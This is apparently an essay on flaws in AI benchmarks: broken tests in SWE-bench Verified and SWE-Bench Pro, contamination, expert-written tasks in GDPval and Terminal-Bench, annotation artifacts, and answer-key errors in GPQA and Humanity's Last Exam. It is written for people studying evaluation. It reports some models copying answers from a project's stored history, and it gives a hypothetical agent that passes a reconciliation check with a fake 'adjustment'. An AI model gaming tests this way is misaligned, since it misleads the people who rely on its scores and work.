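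The latest scores on SWE-bench Verified are higher than models should be able to reach, given these faults. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a record of the company's own test runs, shows Claude Opus 5 solving 485 of the 500 problems (97.0%) in September 2026. At most 418 problems are free of the faults that OpenAI found, so Opus 5 must have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have memorized the repairs or guessed the required names from naming patterns elsewhere in the code, and some of the problems may have been fairer than the reviewers thought. DeepSeek V4 Pro came second with 96.4%, but the gap of three problems is too small for a buyer to conclude much from it. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

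### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built to fix the older benchmark's weaknesses. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects, including some that would take a professional days. The reference solutions change 107 lines on average. In SWE-bench Verified, about nine tenths of the problems are rated at under an hour, and their solutions average 14 lines or fewer.

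The problems in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* still came from code histories, but according to the paper, human experts turned the scattered notes behind each change into a problem statement and a list of requirements, including function names where the tests depended on them. Other checks were meant to catch irrelevant tests and tests that pass or fail at random. In this format, the instructions for the Pylint problem should include `get_annotation`.

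Scale also tried to prevent contamination. It took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, hoping this would discourage AI companies from training on the code. These licences oblige anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own code on the same terms. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups. When Scale first published results, GPT-5 scored 14.9% on the private tasks, about eight points lower than on the public ones. The difference could be because GPT-5 had memorised some of the public code, or because the private code is harder.

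The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and two reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task before a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

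The human additions had not removed the old faults. Some tests still depended on details missing from the prompt, and some prompts omitted whole requirements. Other prompts were misleading. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions ask for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Some tests were also so weak that incomplete repairs could pass them.

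#### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken ones will score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. The minimum is 7.7 points using the agents' count of broken tasks and 14.4 using the engineers'. The model almost certainly failed some sound tasks, in which case broken tasks contributed more than the minimum.

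Weak tests account for some of those points, since a model can pass them with an incomplete repair. They probably don't account for all of the points, because the agents judged weak tests to be the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in only 9.4%. A model may also guess an unstated name correctly, especially if the project names its functions consistently.

Correct answers could also come from memory, despite the licences. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have added footnotes about signs of memorization to their scores on SWE-Bench Pro. A model may not need to remember the solution, though. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped the benchmark in June 2026 because some models had copied the answers from the project's stored history. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

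#### An auditor that also takes the test

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits, and its rivals were doing well on this one. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* attributes the score of 80.3% to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Artificial Analysis's ranking, OpenAI's coding agent running GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 64 to 84 on other tests. Discrediting the benchmark suited OpenAI. Ganhotra also complains that the company published its findings without labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check them task by task.

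Still, OpenAI had produced SWE-bench Verified itself and had recommended its successor only five months before the second audit, so both audits meant admitting that it had been wrong. Datacurve also found serious problems, though it makes a competing benchmark and so has its own interest in that result. *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by the coding-tool vendor Morph, quotes Datacurve's finding that the verifiers accepted incorrect code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a large share of the tasks is broken, but the exact figure of 30% is much less certain.

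Scale released a second version of the public set in September 2026, with 642 validated tasks. Morph reports that every reference solution passes its tests. This check finds tests that can't run or that contradict the original repair, but it can't find tests that are too strict. For example, the reference solution that introduced `get_annotation` would pass a test that requires it.

### Tests written for colleagues

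OpenAI blames the faults on where the tasks came from. People working on the same project write issues and pull requests for each other. A maintainer who reads a vague issue can ask its author what it meant, or may remember an earlier discussion. The programmer who writes the tests usually has the finished code open and wants to check whether this particular change works, so it is reasonable for a test to call `get_annotation` by name. The same test is unfair when a benchmark designer uses it on code by someone who never saw the original fix.

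Designers can put the missing context into the prompt, as Scale tried to do, but this changes the task. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows a SWE-Bench Pro prompt that is 6,008 characters long and mentions about 39 names from the code. Snorkel AI is promoting its own benchmark, so it presumably didn't pick a typical case. Even so, a programmer given instructions like these has much less to work out than one given the original request, and working out what a request involves is part of the job.

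OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write benchmarks specifically to test models. Such benchmarks would probably have fewer unfair tests, but they would lack some advantages of tasks taken from existing code. A bug from an existing project affected a user, and the maintainers cared enough to accept a fix. Designers can also collect thousands of these problems for much less than commissioning them would cost.

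People who report bugs don't choose them to make a model fail, so there is no pressure to make the tests hard, at least until a benchmark designer starts selecting the hardest reports. New reports also appear every day, so a benchmark can keep adding problems more recent than a model's training data. Ganhotra describes a benchmark, LiveCodeBench, that does something similar with dated coding problems.

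Taking tasks from existing code still involves selection. Brand and Denain found that Django supplied nearly half of SWE-bench Verified and that 87% of the tasks were bug fixes. The benchmark's reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. That may be optimistic, because in a small trial four problems rated at under 15 minutes took engineers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The designers had kept only merged changes that came with tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. The reviewers then removed unclear issues, which made the scoring fairer but the tasks less like a software team's ordinary work.

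Brand and Denain concluded that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by itself. Since the audits, that evidence looks much weaker, because a model may score well by recalling solutions from its training data. Passing the tests is also a lower standard than maintainers apply. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing patches.

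### Exams written for people

Examiners wrote their exams to test people, so they could rely on facts about people that may not hold for models. Exams may therefore be a less safe source of tasks than they seem, even though, unlike code histories, they were written as tests.

Some benchmarks, for example, reuse medical licensing exams, whose written papers cover only a small part of what doctors do. Such an exam can still be informative about a human candidate because the candidate has spent years in lectures and on hospital wards. Someone who has learned enough to answer a question about chest pain has usually also learned how to question a patient and notice that the patient looks ill. The exam doesn't have to test those skills directly if people tend to learn them together, and trainee doctors also work under supervision.

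A model can learn the answers from textbooks and past papers without acquiring the other skills, in which case the same mark supports a much weaker conclusion. Extrapolation from the exam to the ward is the step that fails in the chain of inferences from the first section. Any evidence for that step came from human candidates, so researchers have to test it again for models. The medical AI student whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed had encountered this problem with multiple-choice tests.

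Examiners' assumptions can also shape the questions. AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that are convenient to work with by hand. This hardly matters for human candidates, because a student who can solve a problem with small numbers can solve it with large ones, given a calculator. But language models struggled with larger numbers, as Bean and colleagues note, so a good AIME score could hide a weakness that examiners had no reason to test for. Models that can run code can now use a program for the arithmetic, which makes this weakness less important. A designer who reuses an exam still has to check what else the examiners assumed.

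One such assumption is that a person who understands a question in one wording will normally understand it in others, so examiners rarely ask the same question in several wordings. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so Bean and colleagues suggest adding reworded versions of questions.

Contamination is also a problem with reused exams, because past papers and worked solutions are often online. Designers can partly avoid it by using a competition that sets new problems every year and testing a model on a paper released after its training. Old question collections can also carry mistakes into the benchmark, such as the wrong answers in MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions.

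Researchers could test whether a licensing exam is informative about models by giving several models both the exam and realistic clinical tasks, and having doctors judge the results. If the models with better exam marks also did better on the clinical tasks, the exam would be an easy way to compare models. The pass mark would still need separate evidence, because examiners set it for people with clinical training, and a model that reaches it may lack skills that every human candidate near that mark has.

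## Tasks written by working professionals

A benchmark designer with a bigger budget can hire professionals to write tasks for testing AI models, based on work they have done themselves, instead of reusing tasks that programmers and examiners wrote for other purposes. OpenAI did this for GDPval, which had the best coverage for its size of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe in *GDPval* how they built the benchmark's 1,320 tasks, 220 of which are public.

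### From GDP to a list of jobs

The designers selected the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, finance and health care. They then chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, except in retail trade, where they found only four. This gave them 44 occupations.

Total wages are the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, so a large occupation can qualify even if its salaries are modest. Two million clerks earning $40,000 each would earn $80 billion in total, four times as much as 50,000 surgeons earning $400,000 each. This is why GDPval includes order clerks and recreation workers alongside lawyers and financial managers.

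To find out which occupations were mostly digital, the designers had GPT-4o label the tasks that the O\*NET database lists for each one. They gave more weight to tasks that the database rates as frequent, important and relevant. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. Surprisingly, registered nurses qualified. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the same test as separating physical work from everything else, so tasks such as explaining a treatment to a patient's family may have counted as digital even though they aren't done on a computer.

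For nursing, GDPval tests only work done at a computer. A good score on its nursing tasks is evidence that a model can write care plans and clinical notes, but a hospital can infer very little from it about the rest of nursing.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think it is a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP or from an official list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the sectors where the best models are worth their price. Their benchmark therefore covers subjects such as chip design, quantitative trading and AI research, and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on it.

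Which choice is better depends on what the score is for. Professionals didn't make that choice for GDPval; the estate agents OpenAI hired, for example, had no say in whether the benchmark included estate agency.

### From a job to a task

Authors needed at least four years' experience in their occupation, and had 14 on average. They also had to show a record of promotion and management responsibility, and pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten.

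Each task author turned a piece of work into a request, often with reference files, and a finished product called the deliverable. In one example from a 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* by Patwardhan and colleagues, the model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. It gets a document of reservation steps and a file of screenshots, and must turn them into a procedure manual for the other concierges, formatted for print and screen. The task author also makes a manual, and professional graders compare the model's with it.

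Patwardhan and colleagues write that every task comes from actual work. OpenAI is a little more careful in its announcement, where it allows for deliverables that are "similarly constructed" to real ones.

Authors also matched their requests to O\*NET's task lists so that the designers could see what the benchmark covered. The public tasks cover 26 of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities (63%), but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks (14%). The full benchmark is six times as large and presumably covers more of them.

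Every task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. OpenAI's models first screened each submission for problems such as missing files or work that looked too simple, though task authors could disagree with them. A general reviewer checked that the task followed the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation then judged whether the work was typical, and whether another professional could do it with the materials supplied. Another expert worked with the author to improve the task until it was good enough.

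Most of the reviewers had written tasks themselves. OpenAI's researchers read all the early submissions and made reviewers of the people who consistently wrote good ones. This probably made the reviewing more consistent, but it also selected people who shared the researchers' idea of a good task and may have shared their blind spots.

Experts rated the tasks 4.43 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation. They rated each task separately, so the ratings don't show whether the tasks together cover the job. If five lawyers each submitted a contract review, every task would be typical, but the benchmark would contain no litigation. OpenAI tried to prevent this by recruiting lawyers from different practice areas and sizes of firm. Randomly sampling tasks from a month of professionals' work would be a stronger safeguard than letting them choose what to submit.

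Patwardhan and colleagues say that a GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average. Their appendix gives a mean of 8.6 hours for the full set, but a few very long tasks (the longest is 605 hours) pull up the mean. The median is four hours, so a typical task takes about half a day rather than a full one. The task writers estimated these times, and reviewers checked them.

The professionals made many of the decisions about each task, within limits the designers set. They chose the piece of work, wrote the request, selected the files and produced the deliverable that served as the standard for the model. The designers chose the occupations, required work that one person could finish alone at a computer, and set the rules that reviewers applied.

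### What the tasks leave out

This arrangement gave OpenAI a range of work that no small research team could have invented, in the formats people use, such as spreadsheets, slide decks, engineering drawings and audio. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on a lot of tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down. It also excludes tasks that need proprietary software, personal information or communication with other people.

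These exclusions matter much more for occupations that mostly involve dealing with people. A film editor may spend days alone with the footage, but a sales manager or customer service representative spends most of the day with other people, so GDPval tests the paperwork around their jobs. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks in general neglect interpersonal work, and even a benchmark based on a list of real occupations can't correct this if its rules exclude conversation.

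GDPval tasks also give the model exact instructions at the start. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. A GDPval task begins after somebody has made that decision. The graders, who came from the same occupations, rated 89% of the prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. This suggests that the prompts work well as written instructions, but it doesn't measure how often professionals get instructions like these without having to question somebody first.

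Patwardhan and colleagues studied this gap by rewriting the prompts to leave out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. The new prompts were on average 42% as long as the originals. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work lower than with the full prompts, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context.

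The drop could have two causes. A model may be unable to find the right sheet in a workbook, which is a real weakness because professionals do this every day. Or the short prompt may leave out something nobody could work out from the files, such as the client wanting a one-page summary. Comparing models with professionals given the same short prompts would separate these causes, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how professionals performed. The experiment also used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with the benchmark's main results.

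### Where the scores stand

When GDPval came out in September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the professional's or better, though two graders often disagreed about the same work. The top figure had reached roughly 74% by the 2026 poster. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI has said that it wants to add more interactive tasks, including some that require the model to handle ambiguity. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which launched that model in September 2026, include neither GDPval nor a successor to it. Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside evaluator, still runs its own adaptation of the tasks, GDPval-AA v2, and places GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the standard formula for Elo, a rating system from chess, the lower-rated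 model would still win about 44% of the time. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have done less work on each deliverable.

Models have done less well on tests that include more of the job than the one that produced the 84.9% score. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including those two newer ones, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

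The contrast suggests that the parts GDPval leaves out are harder for models than the parts it includes. This inference is tentative because a share of marks and a rate of wins or ties are different measures, and Epoch AI is one small organisation with unusual work.

### Writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, can't leave the judging to people as GDPval could. Each task needs a verifier that accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) describes how he and other contributors have approached this over hundreds of tasks.

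Most of the early tasks were problems that a contributor had faced at work. The typical contributor was an engineer or researcher who made one or two tasks. A task needs instructions, a verifier, a controlled environment with the necessary files and software, and either a solution or a convincing argument that one exists. The solution may use only the information an agent would have. If it goes straight to the answer without investigating, Bercovich suspects that the author relied on knowledge missing from the instructions.

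His rough test of good instructions is to imagine two experts each writing a verifier from them. Any solution that passes one verifier should pass the other. The instructions for the Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified would fail this test, because hardly anyone who read the bug report would write a verifier that checks for a function called `get_annotation`.

Task authors often discover other correct solutions by watching agents attempt the task. Bercovich recommends running agents in batches of five and reading the logs of the failures to see whether the task was hard or just unfair. If the author suspects that the verifier is wrong, they can temporarily add hints to the instructions, or even name the method. If the agent still fails, the verifier may be faulty.

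Writing benchmark tasks is specialised work, and Bercovich argues that people who know a field usually aren't trained for it. A task author has to anticipate the many legitimate routes to an answer and the ways an agent might get the reward without doing the job. In Bercovich's experience, experts in a field are very good at finding problems in a task but can rarely certify that it is correct.

People without field knowledge can mistake a weak task for a good one because it sounds specialised. Suppose a task involves calibrating a mass spectrometer, and its instructions are full of technical terms. A programmer might assume the task is difficult, while a chemist might see that it only requires looking up one constant.

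An earlier generation of Terminal-Bench assigned reviewers at random, which Bercovich now considers a mistake. The reviewers had made tasks themselves, so they were good at cleaning up instructions and files. But they couldn't tell whether the underlying idea was good, and cleanup doesn't fix a bad idea. He wants a reviewer who has made a task before, could personally solve the one under review, and ideally stays with the author from the first proposal until the task enters the benchmark.

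Even well-matched reviewers and authors keep having the same argument, in which the reviewer thinks the instructions leave something out and the author replies that everyone in the field would know it. Bercovich would make the author cite an authoritative source, much as Wikipedia does. He also suggests adding the disputed fact to the instructions and running the agents again. If a very hard task becomes very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew that one fact, and it's a weak task whoever was right.

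This account is based on one contributor's experience and his conversations with others, not a controlled study. Bercovich gives no figures for how many bad tasks got past randomly assigned reviewers or how many get past matched ones. He may also overrate the skill of building tasks because he has spent years learning it. But his account is detailed enough to be believable, and the mistake he admits to counts against this bias, since those reviewers knew how to build tasks but lacked knowledge of the field.

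Some tasks reviewed at this level have taken months, with the author and reviewer together spending well over forty hours on them. At forty hours per task, a benchmark as large as GDPval would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. Bercovich thinks most benchmarks should have fewer, better tasks, but this would mean giving up much of the coverage GDPval was built to provide.

### Who can turn a task down

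Benchmark designers can have some people supply the field knowledge and others do the engineering, rather than look for people with both skills. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) divided the work this way when they built Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with more than 250 experts.

A professional submits a past project that took days or weeks, along with its input files, the software, the expected result and a proposed scoring method. Reviewers grade the submission much as they would a conference paper, from "major revision" to "strong accept". Engineers then turn it into a task an agent can run, write the scoring code and test the task, sending it back to the professional if they find gaps. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference result is correct, that the scoring is neither too strict nor too lenient, and that the instructions give enough context.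 When Sun and colleagues published, 323 of the 1,490 tasks hadn't yet passed this last check.

The engineers' needs affect which tasks are included as well as how they are scored. Sun and colleagues would reject a task such as "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target to check. They would accept a request to reproduce a particular existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. Game designers are surely paid to design new games far more often than to reproduce existing ones. Professionals supplied the tasks, but any that couldn't be scored automatically were excluded, however typical they were of the job.

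*Xpertbench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research team, leaves more of the scoring to the professionals. Task writers needed at least three years' experience and had to pass an exam in their field and write a trial task. They learned in training how a professional task differs from an exam question. Each writer could submit up to three tasks, with a reference answer for each. A language model then drafted the scoring criteria, and the task's writer or another expert rewrote and weighted them. Another expert in the field reviewed the result, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

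An internal panel chose which tasks to keep in *Xpertbench*. It wanted work that was common in the profession, had clear criteria for success and was hard for current models. Being common and being hard often conflict, because much of professionals' everyday work is no longer hard for models. *Xpertbench* doesn't make clear how selective the panel was, since it reports an initial pool of "over 1,000" submissions and a final set of 1,346.

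HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of conversations about health. Its 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging a model's replies, but language models generated many of the conversations.

| Benchmark | Who chooses the fields | Who supplies the task | Who builds the scoring | Who can reject a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Designers, from GDP and wage data | Professional | Professionals, who compare deliverables | General reviewer, then reviewers from the occupation |
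| Terminal-Bench | Contributors, by what they submit | Contributor | The same contributor | Reviewers, ideally ones who could solve the task |
| Agents' Last Exam | Designers, from official occupation lists | Professional | Engineers, from the professional's proposal | First reviewers, then a committee of experts |
| XpertBench | Designers | Professional | Language model, then professionals | Internal panel, then experts in the field |

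Sun and colleagues state that lay workers couldn't have supplied tasks like theirs. That is plausible for week-long engineering projects, but they didn't test it. Measuring how much the specialists added would require a controlled comparison.

### Should practitioners lead the design?

In most of these benchmarks, professionals write the tasks and somebody else runs the project. Lee (2026) argues in *Position* that people who know the work should lead instead, including economists and organisational researchers as well as practitioners. They would define what a realistic task is, what quality is acceptable and which failures matter. Machine-learning researchers would supply the infrastructure, such as reproducible scoring and numbered versions of the test set. Lee says that SWE-bench works because practising engineers recognise its tasks as genuine.

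SWE-bench is an awkward example for him because its bugs are genuine but some of its tests reject correct repairs. Recognising a bug doesn't help anyone notice the faulty tests.

Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, give a better argument for having practitioners write tasks. They argue that only someone with authority in a field can decide what a benchmark should count as a correct answer. Their example is a test of whether models can pick out medical terms in Mexican health records. A clinician has to decide which answers are right, but the test also needs an engineer to write the scoring, a statistician to choose a representative set of records and a developer to keep it running. Hardly anyone has all four skills, so clinicians who lack the other three can't contribute.

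Daniel and colleagues want technology that would let such experts write benchmarks directly, and are promoting their own platform for publishing regional benchmarks. Better tools could take over much of the programming, but it's less clear that they could supply the suspicion Bercovich describes.

Suppose an accountant writes a task in which an agent must reconcile a company's books with its bank statement, and the verifier checks that the remaining difference is zero. An agent can pass by adding an "adjustment" for whatever amount is missing. Any accountant would spot this in a colleague's work, but this one may not think to guard against it in an agent, because colleagues who did it would lose their jobs. An engineer who tests agents for a living would expect the trick, but might ban all adjustments, including legitimate ones for bank charges.

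Practitioners also know how people do the job now. Sun and colleagues asked for tasks that involve the software that professionals would use, and 34% of their public tasks name a program with a graphical interface as the main tool. The agents mostly avoided these programs and wrote scripts instead. Whether that matters depends on how the file will be used. A client who only wants a finished part won't care how the agent drew it, but an architect who has to move a wall in the model next week will care if the script produced something nobody can edit. Although the engineer is more likely to foresee that agents will write scripts, the architect knows whether doing so spoils the work.

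Who leads the writing of a task matters less than who can reject it. A practitioner should be able to reject a task because the answer is wrong or because nobody does such work. Someone experienced in testing agents should be able to reject it because the verifier is unfair or easy to cheat. Agents' Last Exam comes close to this by requiring a task to satisfy both its engineers and its expert committee. Terminal-Bench is meant to achieve the same thing with one reviewer who has both skills, which needs fewer reviewers if such a person exists.

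Lee's proposal is more persuasive when applied to choosing what to measure, where designers have kept most of the control. Even there, leaving the choice to whichever practitioners volunteer can leave gaps in coverage. Sun and colleagues divide digital work into 55 areas and count 6 covered by Terminal-Bench and 16 by GDPval. (Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, but its designers defined the areas.) Terminal-Bench was never meant to cover the whole economy, and people who volunteer for a command-line benchmark bring command-line problems. A benchmark led by practitioners would still need someone to notice which professions were missing and recruit people from them.

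## How authors' habits and incentives distort tasks

Whoever leads the design, task writers develop time-saving habits and adjust their work to what that person rewards. Both tendencies can change what a task measures, even when every writer is competent and honest.

### Shortcuts that become clues

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, a popular kind of test in the 2010s. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. For SNLI, a large 2015 collection of these items, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

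Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it scored about 53%.

The workers' shortcuts had left clues to the labels in the hypotheses. A quick way to write a false hypothesis is to negate something, so "nobody" and "never" usually indicated a contradiction. For a true hypothesis, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For one that might be true, they added a reason. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was selling them to provide for her family. These additions made the hypotheses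 longer, so length was also a clue to the label.

SNLI's designers probably taught the workers some of these habits. Their instructions used the example of two dogs running through a field. The true hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and the possible one had puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly each word was associated with a label as

log [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) × *p*(label) ) ]

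which is zero if the word gives no information about the label. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with true hypotheses.

A reviewer checking these items one at a time would have found nothing wrong, because each hypothesis fit the instructions. The clues only show up across thousands of items, and they are hard to remove afterwards. For example, if a designer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word then indicates that the label is one of the other two.

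Gururangan and colleagues then retrained three leading models. The best scored 93.4% on the items that the classifier had guessed correctly and 72.7% on the rest, so its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability to compare two sentences. The 72.7% is also an unreliable measure of that ability, because the remaining items include some whose clues point to the wrong label, and a model that has learned the clues will do especially badly on those.

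In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied the habits of individual workers who wrote text for three datasets, including the multiple-choice sets OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Only 84 people wrote OpenBookQA's 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%. BERT, a standard language model at the time, learned to recognise the most productive writers from their text. For the top five in CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications, were between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1.

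BERT's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4% when its input included the identity of each question's author. Its accuracy on questions by authors whose work was not in its training data was between 12 and 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the most productive authors had simply written harder questions. They left one author's questions out of the training data, then moved between 10% and 30% of them back in. Accuracy on that author's other questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, in both multiple-choice datasets. BERT had therefore done worse because it hadn't been trained on the author's writing, not because the questions were especially hard. The same experiment made little difference on MultiNLI, where 380 people had written about 400,000 examples.

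### What later benchmarks changed

In these studies, researchers trained a model on one part of a dataset and tested it on another, so it could learn the authors' habits from thousands of examples. Many newer benchmarks have no training set. Designers also spread the writing among more people. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an average of two or three each, compared with 65 each for OpenBookQA. The old datasets still contain clues to the answers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again found that "nobody" and "never" mark contradictions in SNLI.

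*HypoNLI* (2020) mentions two other remedies, both of which make a dataset slower and more expensive to build. In adversarial filtering, designers use a model to find items that are easy to guess and remove or replace them. In multi-round annotation, authors write items that a model gets wrong, then researchers train a stronger model and the authors try again.

These methods remove many shallow clues, since a model that has learned which label "nobody" predicts will get an item ending in that word right. But they also count an item as good only if a model gets it wrong, and writing a good question isn't the easiest way to cause an error.

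### Paying for difficulty

Designers can reward difficulty without relying on models. Specialists wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They earned more when other experts in the field chose the recorded answer and skilled people from outside the field didn't.

According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people from outside the field scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

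This arrangement gives the author two opposing goals, since outsiders must get the question wrong and experts must get it right. Outsiders will get an obscure or ambiguous question wrong, but experts probably will too. A wrong answer key also costs the author money, because experts who answer correctly will be marked wrong.

Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. In a post hosted by NYU, the GPQA team explained that a question could be included in Diamond only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. Experts can still agree with a wrong answer key by accident, so the team thought that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions had an objectively correct answer.

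A later check suggests that the true figure is near the top of that range. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had experts review worked solutions to the Diamond questions, and they marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because they seriously disagreed with the original authors. The reviewers started from the authors' explanations, which may have made them too ready to agree.

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra the top score, 96.3%. A model that missed only the seven unreliable questions would score 96.5%, so the benchmark can measure almost no further improvement.

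*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) rewarded people for writing questions that the leading models of the time couldn't answer. It had a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper. Questions were tested on the models before human reviewers saw them. If a question required an exact answer, every model had to fail. If it was multiple-choice, one model could be right, in case it had guessed.

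Authors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 went on to review. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the questions and suggested improvements, and a second round of review picked the best. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. They could mark a question "unsure" if the answer didn't convince them, but nobody had to solve each question independently before it entered the benchmark.

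Those five minutes saved a lot of labour. One specialist spending an hour on each of the 13,000 questions would have needed more than six years of full-time work. Checking only the 2,500 final questions would have taken a little over a year.

Esposito and Zhang's economic model helps explain why designers skip such checks. A designer pays the whole cost of checking but receives only part of the benefit, because most of it goes to people who use the scores. Suppose checking a question costs $60 and is worth $100 in total. A designer who receives 30% of that value would spend $60 to gain $30, and so has no financial reason to check the question.

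### How filtering on failure collects wrong answers

Thorough checking matters more after a filter like HLE's than before it. If a question's answer key is wrong, the filter will almost always count a model's correct answer as a failure, which makes the question look hard.

In a hypothetical example, authors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. The models miss all 50 of these and 190 (20%) of the other 950. The filter keeps the 240 missed questions, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

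In general, if a fraction *w* of submissions have wrong keys and models miss a fraction *m* of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

*w* / [ *w* + *m*(1 − *w*) ]

| Sound questions that models miss | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the filter removes nothing) | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
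| 5% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 1% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

The authors are equally careful in every row. The share of flawed questions rises because better models answer more of the sound questions correctly, so fewer sound questions pass the filter. A designer who used HLE's procedure today, with submissions of the same quality, would collect a larger share of flawed questions than HLE's organisers did.

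The calculation leaves out two things that would lower the share of wrong keys. Models sometimes make the same mistake as the author, and the filter then removes the question with the wrong key. Reviewers also catch some errors. If they caught half of the 50 in the example, the share would fall from 21% to about 12%.

Questions that models get wrong can also help a designer find mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and checked the answer key for every question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other flagged questions were very hard, or depended on images or on other questions in the exam. HLE's filter would have treated all the flagged questions as promising.

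### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

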